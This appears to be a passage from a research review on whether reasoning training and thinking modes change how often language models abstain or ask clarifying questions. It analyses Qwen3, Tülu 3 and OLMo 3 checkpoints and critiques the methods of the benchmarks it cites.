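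Without a forced ending, some responses never reach a conclusion. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* gave R1 distillations and Qwen3 models up to 10,000 tokens for each unanswerable mathematics problem and told them that "I don't know" was acceptable. Some responses ran out of tokens while the model repeatedly went over the problem. In these cases the model failed to abstain, but it didn't guess an answer either. When these chains of thought were interrupted and the models were asked for an answer, they could correctly abstain in more than half of the cases.

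Stopping earlier can therefore increase abstention, at least when the prompt offers it as an option. The same study tested an existing method that ends the reasoning once the model's intermediate answers agree. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, abstention on unanswerable problems rose from 21.1% to 56.3%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell from 69.7% to 62.7%. The 35-point increase in abstention, with the same weights, is larger than the fall in either AbstentionBench pair. Comparisons of checkpoints are hard to interpret unless they report how many responses hit the limit and how those responses were handled.

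Token limits remain a practical problem with newer models. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, two Qwen3.5 checkpoints lost up to 99% of their responses in thinking mode to truncation and repetition loops. Excluding such responses can bias the results, because models may well loop on the very questions that have something missing.

### A study in which reasoning models asked more

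The evidence so far concerns abstention, but Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, counted the questions models asked and reached a more favourable conclusion about reasoning. They used recorded conversations from a building game based on Minecraft, in which an "architect" who can see the target structure gives instructions to a "builder". An instruction might be ambiguous, such as one that refers to "the red end" of a row with two red ends. They gave each model the conversation up to a point where a question might be useful and had the model continue as one of the players.

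| Model and prompt | Questions asked |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 276 |
| Llama 2 13B, told to think step by step | 303 |
| Llama 2 13B, shown an example with reasoning | 327 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 354 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 278 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 383 |

Madge and colleagues conclude that reasoning increases the tendency to ask, but they count the Llama 3 models, which are ordinary instruct models, as reasoning models. The model that asked the most questions, Llama 3.3 70B, therefore had no reasoning training, and AbstentionBench uses it as a non-reasoning parent.

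The study did not compare any model with its parent. "DeepSeek-R1 8B" must be a distilled model, since R1 is far larger, and the model DeepSeek made it from was not tested. Comparing it with Llama 2 13B mixes the effect of reasoning training with differences in size, pretraining and everything else that changed between two generations of models. Only the three Llama 2 rows use the same weights. They suggest that prompting a model to reason can make it ask more, by 10% with the simple instruction and 18% with the example. The 18% figure is doubtful evidence about reasoning, because the example ends with the builder asking a clarifying question, so the model may simply have imitated it.

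The builder's prompt also stated that the model "MUST include a question" if an instruction might be unclear, and the required response format had a field for one. The builder could place blocks and ask a question in the same reply, whereas a model solving a mathematics problem has to choose between answering and asking. The question counts are also a poor measure of quality. A human coder who checked replies to ambiguous references to places or objects found five relevant questions from Llama 3.3 70B, three from DeepSeek-R1 8B and none from the unprompted Llama 2.

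So this study does not contradict the other two. Reasoning models detect missing information, and they can probably produce a question about it if the prompt both requires and allows one. With a plain prompt, they more often answer anyway.

### Newer models

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with six pairs of reasoning and instruct models, including Qwen3, Olmo 3.1, Falcon-H1 and Phi-4-mini. They used 500 test questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench, whose unanswerable questions are grade-school problems with one variable removed. They set a limit of 10,000 tokens and, in the prompt, warned the model that information might be missing and told it to abstain if so.

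Even with this warning, every reasoning model did worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at answering the others correctly. The instruct models showed the opposite pattern overall, a result that came mainly from four of the six pairs. The problem therefore persists beyond the 2025 models. However, the main statistical test concerns the gap between answering and abstaining, which also grows when a model gets better at answering, so it doesn't measure the size of any fall in abstention.

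Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the gap to reasoning fine-tuning, but their model pairs don't support a claim that strong. For example, they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the instruct version of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but DeepSeek lists the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, as the starting point. The two models were therefore each fine-tuned from the same base, rather than one from the other. The same is true of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The next section covers further questions about the lineage of the Qwen3 pairs.

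The same study also compares several small reasoning models, including R1-Distill-Llama-8B, before and after reinforcement learning. The training used GRPO, with a reward for the right outcome and a penalty for continuing to reason after establishing whether information was missing. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average, chains of thought became 44% shorter, and the models kept their ability to answer. The models abstained more because the training set contained questions with missing information and the reward gave credit for recognising them. The gain might be smaller elsewhere, since the training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks.

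## Qwen3 thinking modes and the separate Instruct and Thinking releases

Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, allows two comparisons that are easy to confuse. The first models, released in April 2025, can either write a chain of thought or answer directly, so a researcher can test the same weights in both modes. In July 2025, the Qwen team began releasing separate Instruct and Thinking models, which have different weights. Researchers might describe either comparison as "Qwen3 with and without thinking", but neither compares a model before and after reinforcement learning.

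### How one model learned both modes

According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the two flagship models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, went through four stages after pretraining:

1. SFT on long chains of thought, mostly solutions that the earlier reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote to problems with checkable answers.
2. Reasoning RL, using GRPO on 3,995 problems that each came with a verifier.
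3. "Thinking mode fusion", a further round of SFT that added the non-thinking mode.
4. General RL on more than 20 kinds of task, including instruction following, open-ended requests and multi-step tool use.

The third stage mixed two kinds of example. For the thinking examples, the model from stage 2 solved the stage 1 problems again, and Qwen kept the good solutions. The non-thinking examples covered a wider range of requests, such as translation, creative writing and role-play. Their thinking section was empty, so the model learned to respond directly after an empty one. A developer turns thinking off by setting `enable_thinking` to false. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the chat template, which formats a conversation for the model, then puts an empty thinking section at the start of the assistant's turn. The model continues as if it had already finished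 thinking.

The six smaller models, from 0.6B to 14B plus 30B-A3B, skipped these four stages and learned both modes by distillation. They first learned to imitate responses that larger models wrote in each mode. Each small model then wrote its own responses, with thinking on or off, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards those of a flagship model. Studies of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B are therefore studies of models that were not themselves trained with reinforcement learning.

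Qwen chose distillation because it took less compute and worked better. Two test runs on the 8B model started from the same partly distilled checkpoint. Reinforcement learning raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while the second kind of distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. The two resulting checkpoints would be useful for studying clarifying questions, because they share a parent and differ only in the last training stage. Qwen reported their scores on mathematics, code and knowledge, but nothing about the questions they ask users.

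### What switching the mode measures

Switching the mode holds the weights fixed, so it measures the effect of writing out reasoning before the response, not the effect of having been trained to reason. Both modes of Qwen3-32B use weights that have been through reasoning RL, so turning thinking off does not restore the model from before stage 2. If RL had halved the clarification rate in both modes, comparing them would not reveal the drop.

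Even the effect of writing out reasoning isn't fully isolated, because the empty section also works as a cue. The thinking examples in stage 3 were solutions to checkable problems, whereas the non-thinking examples included ordinary chat requests. If the non-thinking examples contained more clarifying questions, the model might ask more with thinking off only because it learned different habits for the two modes.

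One of Qwen's internal tests shows how different the effects of mode and training can be. CounterFactQA contains questions with false premises, and the model should recognise the problem instead of making up an answer. Qwen tested Qwen3-32B after each of the last three stages:

| Stage just completed | Thinking | Non-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning RL | 50.4 | Not available |
| Thinking mode fusion | 61.3 | 64.3 |
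| General RL | 68.1 | 66.4 |

Switching the finished model's mode changes the score by 1.7 points. The last two training stages raised the thinking score by 17.7 points, and a researcher who only switched modes would miss that improvement.

This is also one of the few published results for a reasoning model before and after a stage that included agentic tasks. The thinking score rose by 6.8 points during general RL, so training with some agentic tasks doesn't necessarily make a model worse at noticing a false premise. But the stage also rewarded helpfulness and accuracy, and tool use may have contributed nothing to the gain. The table has no score from before reasoning RL, so it's unclear whether that stage had lowered performance. Noticing a false premise is also different from noticing a missing detail that the user could supply.

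### What changes between the Instruct and Thinking releases

The July models have no switch between thinking and non-thinking modes. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI models, noted at the time that Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 had dropped the switch and was exclusively a non-reasoning model. Qwen describes this model as an update of the old non-thinking mode, and the corresponding Thinking model as the result of three more months of work on reasoning. Qwen does not name the starting checkpoint or describe the new data in either model card. The two models probably share an ancestor, but nobody outside Qwen can say where their training diverged.

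The same uncertainty affects any study that includes a Qwen3 "instruct and reasoning" pair, including the one by Tsvilodub and colleagues. Such a pair is either one model in two modes or two separate releases whose relationship is undocumented, so neither kind of pair is known to consist of a checkpoint and a second one trained from it.

The recommended settings also differ. For the 235B pair, Qwen's model cards give these:

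| Setting | Instruct-2507 | Thinking-2507 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Top-p | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Top-k | 20 | 20 |
| Min-p | 0 | 0 |
| Output length in tokens | 16,384 | 32,768, or 81,920 for very hard problems |
| Chat template | No thinking section | Opens a thinking section in every response |

These settings alone could change the clarification rate. For example, if a model's next word has an 80% chance of beginning an answer and a 20% chance of beginning a clarifying question, a temperature below 1 makes the likelier word likelier still. Top-p then keeps the most likely words until their combined probability reaches a threshold, and discards the rest. Under the Instruct settings, the answer's probability rises to 88%, which exceeds the 0.8 threshold, so the model never produces the question. Under the Thinking settings, it rises to 91%, which is below the 0.95 threshold,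 so the model still begins with a question 9% of the time. A real Thinking model would generate many reasoning tokens before this choice, so the actual effect might be larger or smaller. Using identical settings for both models removes this difference, but puts at least one of them outside its recommended range.

Qwen advises developers to remove earlier reasoning from the conversation history, and the Thinking model's chat template does this automatically. When the user replies to a clarifying question, the model's context therefore still contains the question and the reply, but not the reasoning that led to the question.

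The model cards also contain results that show how far the two comparisons can diverge. TAU2 tests a model as a customer-service agent that talks with a simulated customer, so the agent often needs to get details from the other party. The scores are success rates for the 235B models:

| TAU2 domain | April model, non-thinking → thinking | July models, Instruct → Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 64.9 → 40.4 | 74.6 → 71.9 |
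| Airline | 36.0 → 30.0 | 50.0 → 58.0 |
| Telecom | 24.6 → 21.9 | 32.5 → 45.6 |

With the April model, thinking lowered the score in all three domains. Among the July models, the Thinking release scored higher than the Instruct release in two of them, so the April model's disadvantage from thinking in this kind of conversation mostly did not carry over to the next release. The scores don't measure how many questions each model asked, since an agent can also fail by breaking the company's rules or calling the wrong tool.

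### Reasoning with thinking turned off

A model with thinking turned off may still reason at length in its response. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in the original Qwen3-4B. On the 2024 AIME, its responses averaged 16,466 tokens with thinking on and 12,506 with it off. On GPQA, the gap was much larger, with averages of 11,371 and 2,679 tokens. The separate Instruct model of the same size averaged 9,932 tokens on the AIME and solved 63.3% of the problems, compared with 23.3% for the original model with thinking off. Comparing the Instruct and Thinking releases therefore means comparing two models that both reason, at least on hard problems.

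Larger models behave similarly. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With thinking disabled, 99.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's responses to open-ended questions still contained a visible reasoning step.

The thinking mode could affect how a judge scores responses to questions with missing information. With thinking on, a model might write "the ladder's length isn't given, so assume 5 metres" in its chain of thought and give only a number in the response. With thinking off, the same sentence might appear in the response, where a lenient judge could treat it as a caveat and count the response as an abstention. The abstention rate would then differ between modes even though the model guessed both times. Counting a response as an abstention only when it asks the user a question would avoid this problem.

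Leftover reasoning ability is also a problem for training experiments. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) warns that a Qwen3 model trained with thinking disabled might silently resume using its earlier reasoning ability. Researchers could then mistake an old skill for an effect of the new training. The paper's experiments start from Qwen3 base models to avoid this.

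### Instruction following with thinking on and off

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) is the most careful study of the thinking switch. It tested five Qwen3 models, from 1.7B to 32B, on the 541 prompts of IFEval, using the same weights and prompts with thinking on and off. The models always chose the most likely next token, which removes most of the randomness between runs.

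Turning thinking on lowered the share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction by only 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points, but between 10% and 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse. For Qwen3-32B, 4.6% of prompts changed from fail to pass and 6.8% from pass to fail. Some of these changes might also happen after any small alteration to the prompt, so reasoning may not have caused all of them.

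Thinking helped by 5.3 points on instructions that required planning across the whole response, such as counting or structure, but hurt by 8.5 points on those that depended on exact details, such as using no commas. Longer responses explained much of this loss, which shrank to about 2 points when Senthil Kumar compared only responses of similar length. Senthil Kumar defined the two groups of instructions after looking at the Qwen3 results, but the same pattern appeared in all four models from a second family, Tencent's Hunyuan.

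Similarly, a model might ask more about missing dates and less about ambiguous words without changing its overall clarification rate. There is some evidence that thinking changes how models interpret requests. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) found that thinking makes reasoning models, including Qwen3, read "some" and "or" more literally. Studies of clarification should therefore report how many individual requests changed outcome, as well as the two averages.

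The direction of the small average change is uncertain. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives the same IFEval measure for the same five models, and all five score higher with thinking on. For Qwen3-32B, Qwen reports 85.0% with thinking and 83.2% without, whereas Senthil Kumar found 73.9% and 76.2%. Qwen sampled with some randomness, used different settings for each mode and allowed up to 32,768 tokens. It is unclear which differences between the two evaluations reversed the result, but they evidently affect the scores more than the mode does. The model family also matters, since thinking raised the average for three of the four Hunyuan models and left the fourth unchanged.

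Researchers have also suppressed thinking in OLMo 3, which the next section covers along with its training stages.

### Qwen3.5 and later releases

Qwen continued to publish separate Instruct and Thinking variants for a while. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on models that also process images, lists both at each size. More recent models can again run with or without thinking. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B both ways and found that thinking sometimes made it worse at manipulating individual characters.

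*Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models and models from other developers with thinking on and off. It used 2,415 prompts with images, chosen because they tend to provoke badly written responses. With thinking off, models more often left draft reasoning in the response, repeated themselves or contradicted themselves. Among leading models, the gap between modes reached almost 49 percentage points. These failures are less common in normal use than on these prompts, but the results suggest that the two modes of recent models still give a judge quite different text to assess.

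The recommended settings have changed as well. *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, a post by PhilippeEiffel on the discussion page for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, points out that two sections of the model's card disagree. For non-thinking mode on reasoning tasks, one section recommends a strong penalty on words that have already appeared and a temperature of 1.0, compared with 0.7 for Instruct-2507. Two teams could follow the card and still test the model differently. Qwen has also released specialised coding agents, which a later section discusses.

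### Clarifying questions with reasoning on and off

We found no study that counts the clarifying questions asked by a Qwen Instruct and Thinking pair. The closest evidence comes from two benchmarks, published in July 2026, that count the questions models ask with reasoning on and off.

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, introduced RegretBench. Each test starts with an ambiguous request, such as a question about a contestant that could refer to either a man or a woman. The benchmark secretly picks one meaning, and the model can ask a simulated user up to five questions before answering. The score covers the whole conversation:

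```
reward = 1 if the model settles on the intended meaning, otherwise 0
         − cost of the text the model writes
         − penalties, for example for unhelpful questions

regret = reward of a reference strategy − reward of the model
```

Low regret therefore means that the model asked useful questions and then stopped. Three models appear in both the reasoning and non-reasoning parts of the results:

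| Model, reasoning off → on | Average turns | Correct meaning | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.96 → 1.07 | 63.9% → 71.1% | 0.53 → 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.16 → 1.06 | 75.4% → 73.2% | 0.37 → 0.39 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.39 → 1.15 | 79.9% → 79.6% | 0.43 → 0.40 |

The turns appear to be questions, because one model that almost always answered immediately averaged 0.002 turns. With reasoning on, Qwen asked about 11% more questions, DeepSeek 8% fewer and Grok 17% fewer. Grok identified the intended meaning about as often with fewer questions, so its regret fell slightly.

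These differences are small compared with the effects of other changes. Adding one example to Qwen 3.5 Flash's prompt reduced its average from 1.07 turns to 0.95, about as much as turning reasoning off. When the simulated user gave vague replies, the average rose to 1.98. Separate models could differ far more. K2-Think V2, a reasoning model, averaged 4.08 turns, while the non-reasoning K2-V2 almost never asked. Reasoning models therefore do not always ask less, although these two checkpoints may differ in more than reasoning training.

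The average number of turns also doesn't measure how often a model outputs clarifying questions. The average is the same if a model outputs one question for every request, or two questions for half of the requests and guesses on the rest.

The other benchmark, *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers programming. It has 419 coding tasks, each with one to three necessary details removed. Models were told to ask one question at a time if they found an ambiguity, and otherwise to write the code. Recovering all the missing details took about 1.65 questions per task on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic, asked 0.29 questions per task with thinking off and 0.24 with it on. Qwen3-235B-A22B, tested only with thinking off, asked 0.46.

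The output limit was 1,024 tokens without thinking and 8,192 with it. The benchmark treated any response that wasn't code as a question, so it might have counted a response that was cut off before its code began. With so few questions overall, a handful of such errors could account for Claude's small decline.

Both benchmarks concern information that a user could supply. Whether a model declines to answer factual questions can depend much more on the thinking mode. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer more than 58% of questions with thinking off, and gave more false answers with thinking on. This result is only weak evidence about clarification, but it shows that a small effect in one model can't be assumed for others.

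The indirect evidence for Qwen is not enough to predict which of the two separate releases would ask more clarifying questions. The only Qwen model tested for this in both modes asked slightly more with reasoning on. If a Thinking release asked far fewer questions than its Instruct counterpart, differences in training or settings would be a more likely cause than writing out a chain of thought.

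## Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 checkpoints from every training stage

For both Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, the Allen Institute for AI published the checkpoint from the end of every training stage, along with the training data. Each stage starts from the previous stage's checkpoint, so if two consecutive checkpoints behave differently on the same test, the cause is either the stage between them or chance. Researchers can also search the training examples for responses that ask the user a question. Outsiders can't trace a difference between Qwen's Instruct and Thinking releases to a stage of training, because Qwen has not explained how the two are related.

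Tülu 3 began pointing out missing information much less often during supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This suggests that the reinforcement learning is not the main reason a model stops pointing out missing information.

### The two lineages

Tülu 3 takes the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models through SFT, DPO and then RLVR on mathematics and checkable instructions. After RLVR, they are still chat models and do not write a long chain of thought.

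OLMo 3 has more branches than Tülu 3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes Think models, which reason before answering; Instruct models, which answer directly; and RL-Zero models, which go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

```
OLMo 3 Base
├── Think SFT
│   ├── Think DPO → Think (after RL)
│   └── Instruct SFT → Instruct DPO → Instruct (after RL)
└── RL-Zero (separate models for maths, code,
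             instruction following, general tasks and a mix)
```

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) explains that Instruct SFT starts from the Think SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. OLMo 3 Instruct has therefore already had reasoning training, even though it answers without a chain of thought. The Olmo 3.1 pair that Tsvilodub and colleagues tested probably has the same history. If so, their comparison would not show any change in abstention that both models inherited from Think SFT.

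The 7B models in the two main branches learned from roughly these amounts of data:

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.3 million examples with chains of thought | 2.2 million examples without them, some with function calls |
| DPO | 200,000 pairs | 260,000 pairs, some with several turns |
| RL | 105,000 prompts | 172,000 prompts |

About 72% of the Think SFT examples cover mathematics, science and code, and only about 4% come from the chat datasets WildChat and OpenAssistant. QwQ-32B wrote most of the mathematics and code solutions, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the chat responses. Both teacher models had already been trained with reinforcement learning, and QwQ abstained less than any other model in the missing-premise study by Fan and colleagues. If OLMo 3 abstains less after Think SFT, the teachers' reinforcement learning may be part of the cause.

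### Abstention after each Tülu 3 stage

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the Tülu 3 checkpoints on AbstentionBench. These are the averages across its datasets:

| Checkpoint | 8B: abstention recall | 8B: accuracy | 70B: abstention recall | 70B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| Tülu 3 SFT | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| Tülu 3 DPO | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| Tülu 3 RLVR | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

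DPO raised abstention by 10 points at both sizes, and RLVR then lowered it by 2 points and 1 point.

The averages don't show that abstention fell sharply at SFT on questions whose context lacks a key detail, such as a word problem without its numbers. Post-training as a whole left the model worse than the base on these questions, although abstention tended to improve during SFT and DPO in most scenarios. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that public post-training datasets contain few prompts with missing context, so the model gets little training in how to respond to them. They report the later fall after RLVR for abstention in general, not for this scenario.

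The base model's score is the least certain part of this result. AbstentionBench's judge model agreed with human labels 88% of the time, but the labelled responses came from two chat models. The judge may make more mistakes on a base model's responses, which could explain some of the apparent fall at SFT. The comparisons between SFT, DPO and RLVR don't involve a base model, so they are less exposed to this problem.

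The scenario also includes cases that don't call for a clarifying question. In one example, a passage describes a university's annual events, and the question asks about an event in February that the passage doesn't mention. The right response is to say that the passage doesn't mention it, and asking the user a question would add little.

The fall after RLVR is small, although Kirichenko and colleagues call it surprising. The two instruct models that a developer fine-tuned on reasoning traces lost 28 and 20 points on the same benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with the 8B Tülu 3 but went through repeated rounds of SFT and DPO instead, reaches 66%, 15 points above the final Tülu 3 checkpoint. At 70B, Tülu 3 scores higher, at 66% to Llama's 64%. Training choices made before RLVR can evidently matter more than the RLVR stage did here. The paper gives the averages without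 error margins, and there is only one training run at each size, but both sizes moved in the same direction.

Some of the test questions also resemble Tülu 3's training data. That data includes the training portion of CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply comply with, and AbstentionBench uses several parts of CoCoNot as test questions. This similarity probably inflates Tülu 3's gains on false premises and subjective questions. It is unlikely to explain the fall on underspecified context, because none of the benchmark's CoCoNot questions belong to that scenario.

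### Clarifying questions and preference tuning

In an older study, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) counted questions directly. They used 100 recorded chats between people seeking emotional support and people trained to give it. At each of the supporter's turns, they gave a model the real conversation so far and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled each message. A "clarification" checks the meaning of something already said ("Did you mean…?"), and a "follow-up" asks for more information about it.

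Human supporters asked for clarification in 3.05% of their turns and GPT-4 in 0.35%, while the version of GPT-3.5 then used in ChatGPT never did. To look for a cause, Shaikh and colleagues tested a Llama 7B model at several stages of training. PPO in this table refers to reinforcement learning on human preferences, with no verifiable rewards.

| Llama 7B checkpoint | Clarifications | Follow-ups | Both |
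|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.01% | 15.59% | 18.60% |
| SFT | 2.24% | 15.21% | 17.45% |
| SFT, then DPO | 2.11% | 11.21% | 13.32% |
| SFT, then PPO | 2.58% | 12.12% | 14.70% |

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that preference tuning erodes this kind of conversational behaviour, but the evidence is weak for clarifications in their narrow sense. Most of the drop in the clarification rate happened at SFT, and PPO slightly reversed it. The chats contain about 1,100 supporter turns, so the rates correspond to roughly 33 clarifications from the base model, 25 after SFT and 23 after DPO.

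Follow-ups changed more clearly, falling by 26% with DPO and 20% with PPO. Asking a user for a missing travel date might well count as a follow-up under these definitions, because it seeks new information. The combined column is therefore closer to this reference's definition of clarification, and the larger fall in that column came with preference tuning. In each column, the model asked less even though it had no training on verifiable rewards.

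Preference tuning also made the models' questions match human timing less closely. Shaikh and colleagues measured this match with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. For Llama 7B's clarifications, kappa fell from 0.14 after SFT to 0.05 after DPO. They then trained a second model, Mistral 7B, and tested ten checkpoints from each stage. Agreement showed no trend during SFT but declined during DPO. Mistral's clarifications did not become measurably rarer, however. Their rate was 0.47% after SFT and 0.93% after DPO, a difference well within the margin of error.

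The preference data are a likely cause. In UltraFeedback, the dataset used for Mistral's DPO, 13.77% of the preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. Training on these pairs would make a model slightly less likely to ask questions. A judge comparing single responses sees the delay a question causes but not the better answer that might follow.

This may not be true of other preference data. Tülu 3's DPO stage raised abstention, and DeepSeek told the judge for R1's preference rewards to favour clarifying questions when a request was ambiguous. OLMo 3's Think DPO stage reuses about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, but with new preferred responses from Qwen3-32B and rejected ones from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B. The stage would therefore discourage questions if Qwen3-0.6B asks them more often than Qwen3-32B, and encourage them if it asks less often.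 The dataset is public, so anyone can count the questions in the preferred and rejected responses.

### What a stage comparison leaves open

Consecutive checkpoints usually differ in both training method and data. If a model asks fewer questions after SFT, the cause might be imitation itself, or the training examples might contain too few questions.

Ettinger and colleagues ran one experiment that partly separates the two. They took a 7B SFT checkpoint that averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks and trained it in two ways with responses from Qwen3-32B. Training it to imitate those responses lowered the average to 64.5. DPO, with the same responses as the preferred half of each pair, raised it to 72.9. The two methods therefore produced averages 8.4 points apart from the same starting checkpoint and preferred responses. The same design would work for clarification, with responses that ask questions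 in place of good solutions.

The order of stages matters too. Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning from the Think SFT checkpoint and, separately, from the Think DPO checkpoint:

| Benchmark | RL after SFT | RL after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 → 70.7 | 75.1 → 73.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 84.1 → 83.2 | 83.7 → 86.8 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 77.9 → 82.8 | 75.9 → 82.3 |

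On the first two benchmarks, the score rose from one starting point and fell from the other. A result such as "RLVR lowers abstention by 2 points" is therefore specific to the SFT and DPO stages that came before, and might not hold after different ones.

Small changes may also fail to repeat in another training run. The 1,000-step run from the DPO checkpoint raised the GPQA score from 48.6 to 50.2, but the released 7B Think model, which went through reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint, scores 46.2. The stage therefore appears to add 1.6 points in one run and subtract 2.4 in the other. GPQA is one of the noisier benchmarks, and repeated tests of a single model vary by about 1.5 points. AbstentionBench has far more questions, which reduces this noise, but the developers would have to train the model again to measure how much the result varies between training runs.

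A short reinforcement learning stage might understate the effect of longer training. The first 32B Think model was trained for 750 steps. Ettinger and colleagues later continued the run to 2,300 steps and released the result as OLMo 3.1 Think. IFEval rose from 80.6 before reinforcement learning to 89.0 after 750 steps and 93.8 after 2,300, while AlpacaEval fell from 78.6 to 74.2 and then 69.1. Testing all three checkpoints would show whether asking keeps changing as training continues, which is stronger evidence than a single before-and-after difference.

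The tasks also limit the conclusions. Mathematics and precise instruction following each make up 29% of the prompts in Think's RL stage, code makes up 22%, and general chat 20%. A clarifying question might earn reward only on the chat prompts, where a judge model scores responses between 0 and 1 and some prompts are ambiguous requests from real users. But Ettinger and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite another part of the chat prompts for clarity, which may have removed the need to ask.

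RL-Zero could help separate these influences. Its mathematics, code, instruction-following and general models share a base model and a training method but were trained on different tasks. If only the mathematics model rarely asked clarifying questions, the choice of tasks would be the most likely cause. However, a base model's clarification rate is hard to measure, as with DeepSeek's V3-Base. OLMo 3 Base may be somewhat easier to test because its developers deliberately added instructions and chains of thought late in pretraining.

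Finally, developers choose which checkpoint to publish. For Think SFT, Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates, compared the candidates on their benchmarks and in informal tests, and merged the weights of two. The measured effect of the stage includes any effect of this selection.

### Methods from studies of other behaviours

Karouzos and colleagues used the OLMo 3 checkpoints to find out when models start giving similar responses to the same prompt. They tested 13 checkpoints at the 7B size on 15 tasks, generated 16 responses to each prompt, and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

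| Branch | SFT | DPO | RL | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The first figure in the Instruct row compares Instruct SFT with the base model, but Instruct SFT was trained from Think SFT. Think SFT had kept only 38% of the base model's diversity and Instruct SFT has 62%, so this stage increased diversity by 24 percentage points. A researcher who thought Instruct SFT was trained directly from the base model would wrongly conclude that the stage reduced diversity. Researchers could make the same mistake when studying clarifying questions.

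The diversity of a model's responses may also directly affect how often it asks for clarification. If a model asks a clarifying question in 10% of its responses and answers in the rest, training that narrows its range of responses could eliminate the questions even if no reward or example discouraged them.

Karouzos and colleagues also ran the three Think checkpoints with reasoning suppressed, using an empty thinking section as Qwen3 does. Diversity did not recover, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18%. They conclude that the loss of diversity is in the weights and isn't caused by writing a chain of thought. The same test could show whether a Think model asks fewer clarifying questions because of what it learned or because it reasons before responding. Karouzos and colleagues note that the models weren't trained to respond without reasoning, so any unusual behaviour in this test may partly reflect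 an unfamiliar format.

Other parts of the design would transfer easily. All 13 checkpoints used the same sampling settings, even though the base model's recommended temperature was higher. The researchers removed chains of thought and scored only the final responses. They also searched the training data for text from the test sets and found 7% to 30% overlap for six of the 15 tasks.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) instead compares what models represent internally with the answers they give when asked whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Laubrock trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations, on six base models and their post-trained versions. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. In the two models with checkpoints from each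 stage, the answers got worse during SFT. However, post-training improved the answers when the task was to judge whether negated statements were true.

Something similar may happen with missing information, since s1.1 usually answered incomplete problems despite expressing doubts in its chain of thought. A model that answers without a chain of thought produces no such text to examine, but a probe could test whether its activations distinguish complete from incomplete requests.

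*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) followed OLMo 2 through its post-training stages. A probe fitted once gave different results from one refitted at every checkpoint. A fall in a fixed probe's accuracy may only mean that the model now encodes the information differently.

Laubrock also used signal detection theory, which separates how well a judge tells two cases apart from how readily the judge gives one of the answers. For clarification, the two cases are incomplete and complete requests, and the sensitivity is

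```
d′ = z(share of incomplete requests that prompt a question)
     − z(share of complete requests that prompt a question)
```

where *z* converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Suppose a checkpoint asks about 60% of incomplete requests and 20% of complete ones, which gives a d′ of 1.1. If the next checkpoint asks about 40% and 9%, d′ is still 1.1, and the model has only become more reluctant to ask. If it asks about 40% and 20%, d′ falls to 0.6, so its questions have become less well targeted. The clarification rate on incomplete requests falls by 20 points in both cases, and only the complete requests reveal the difference.

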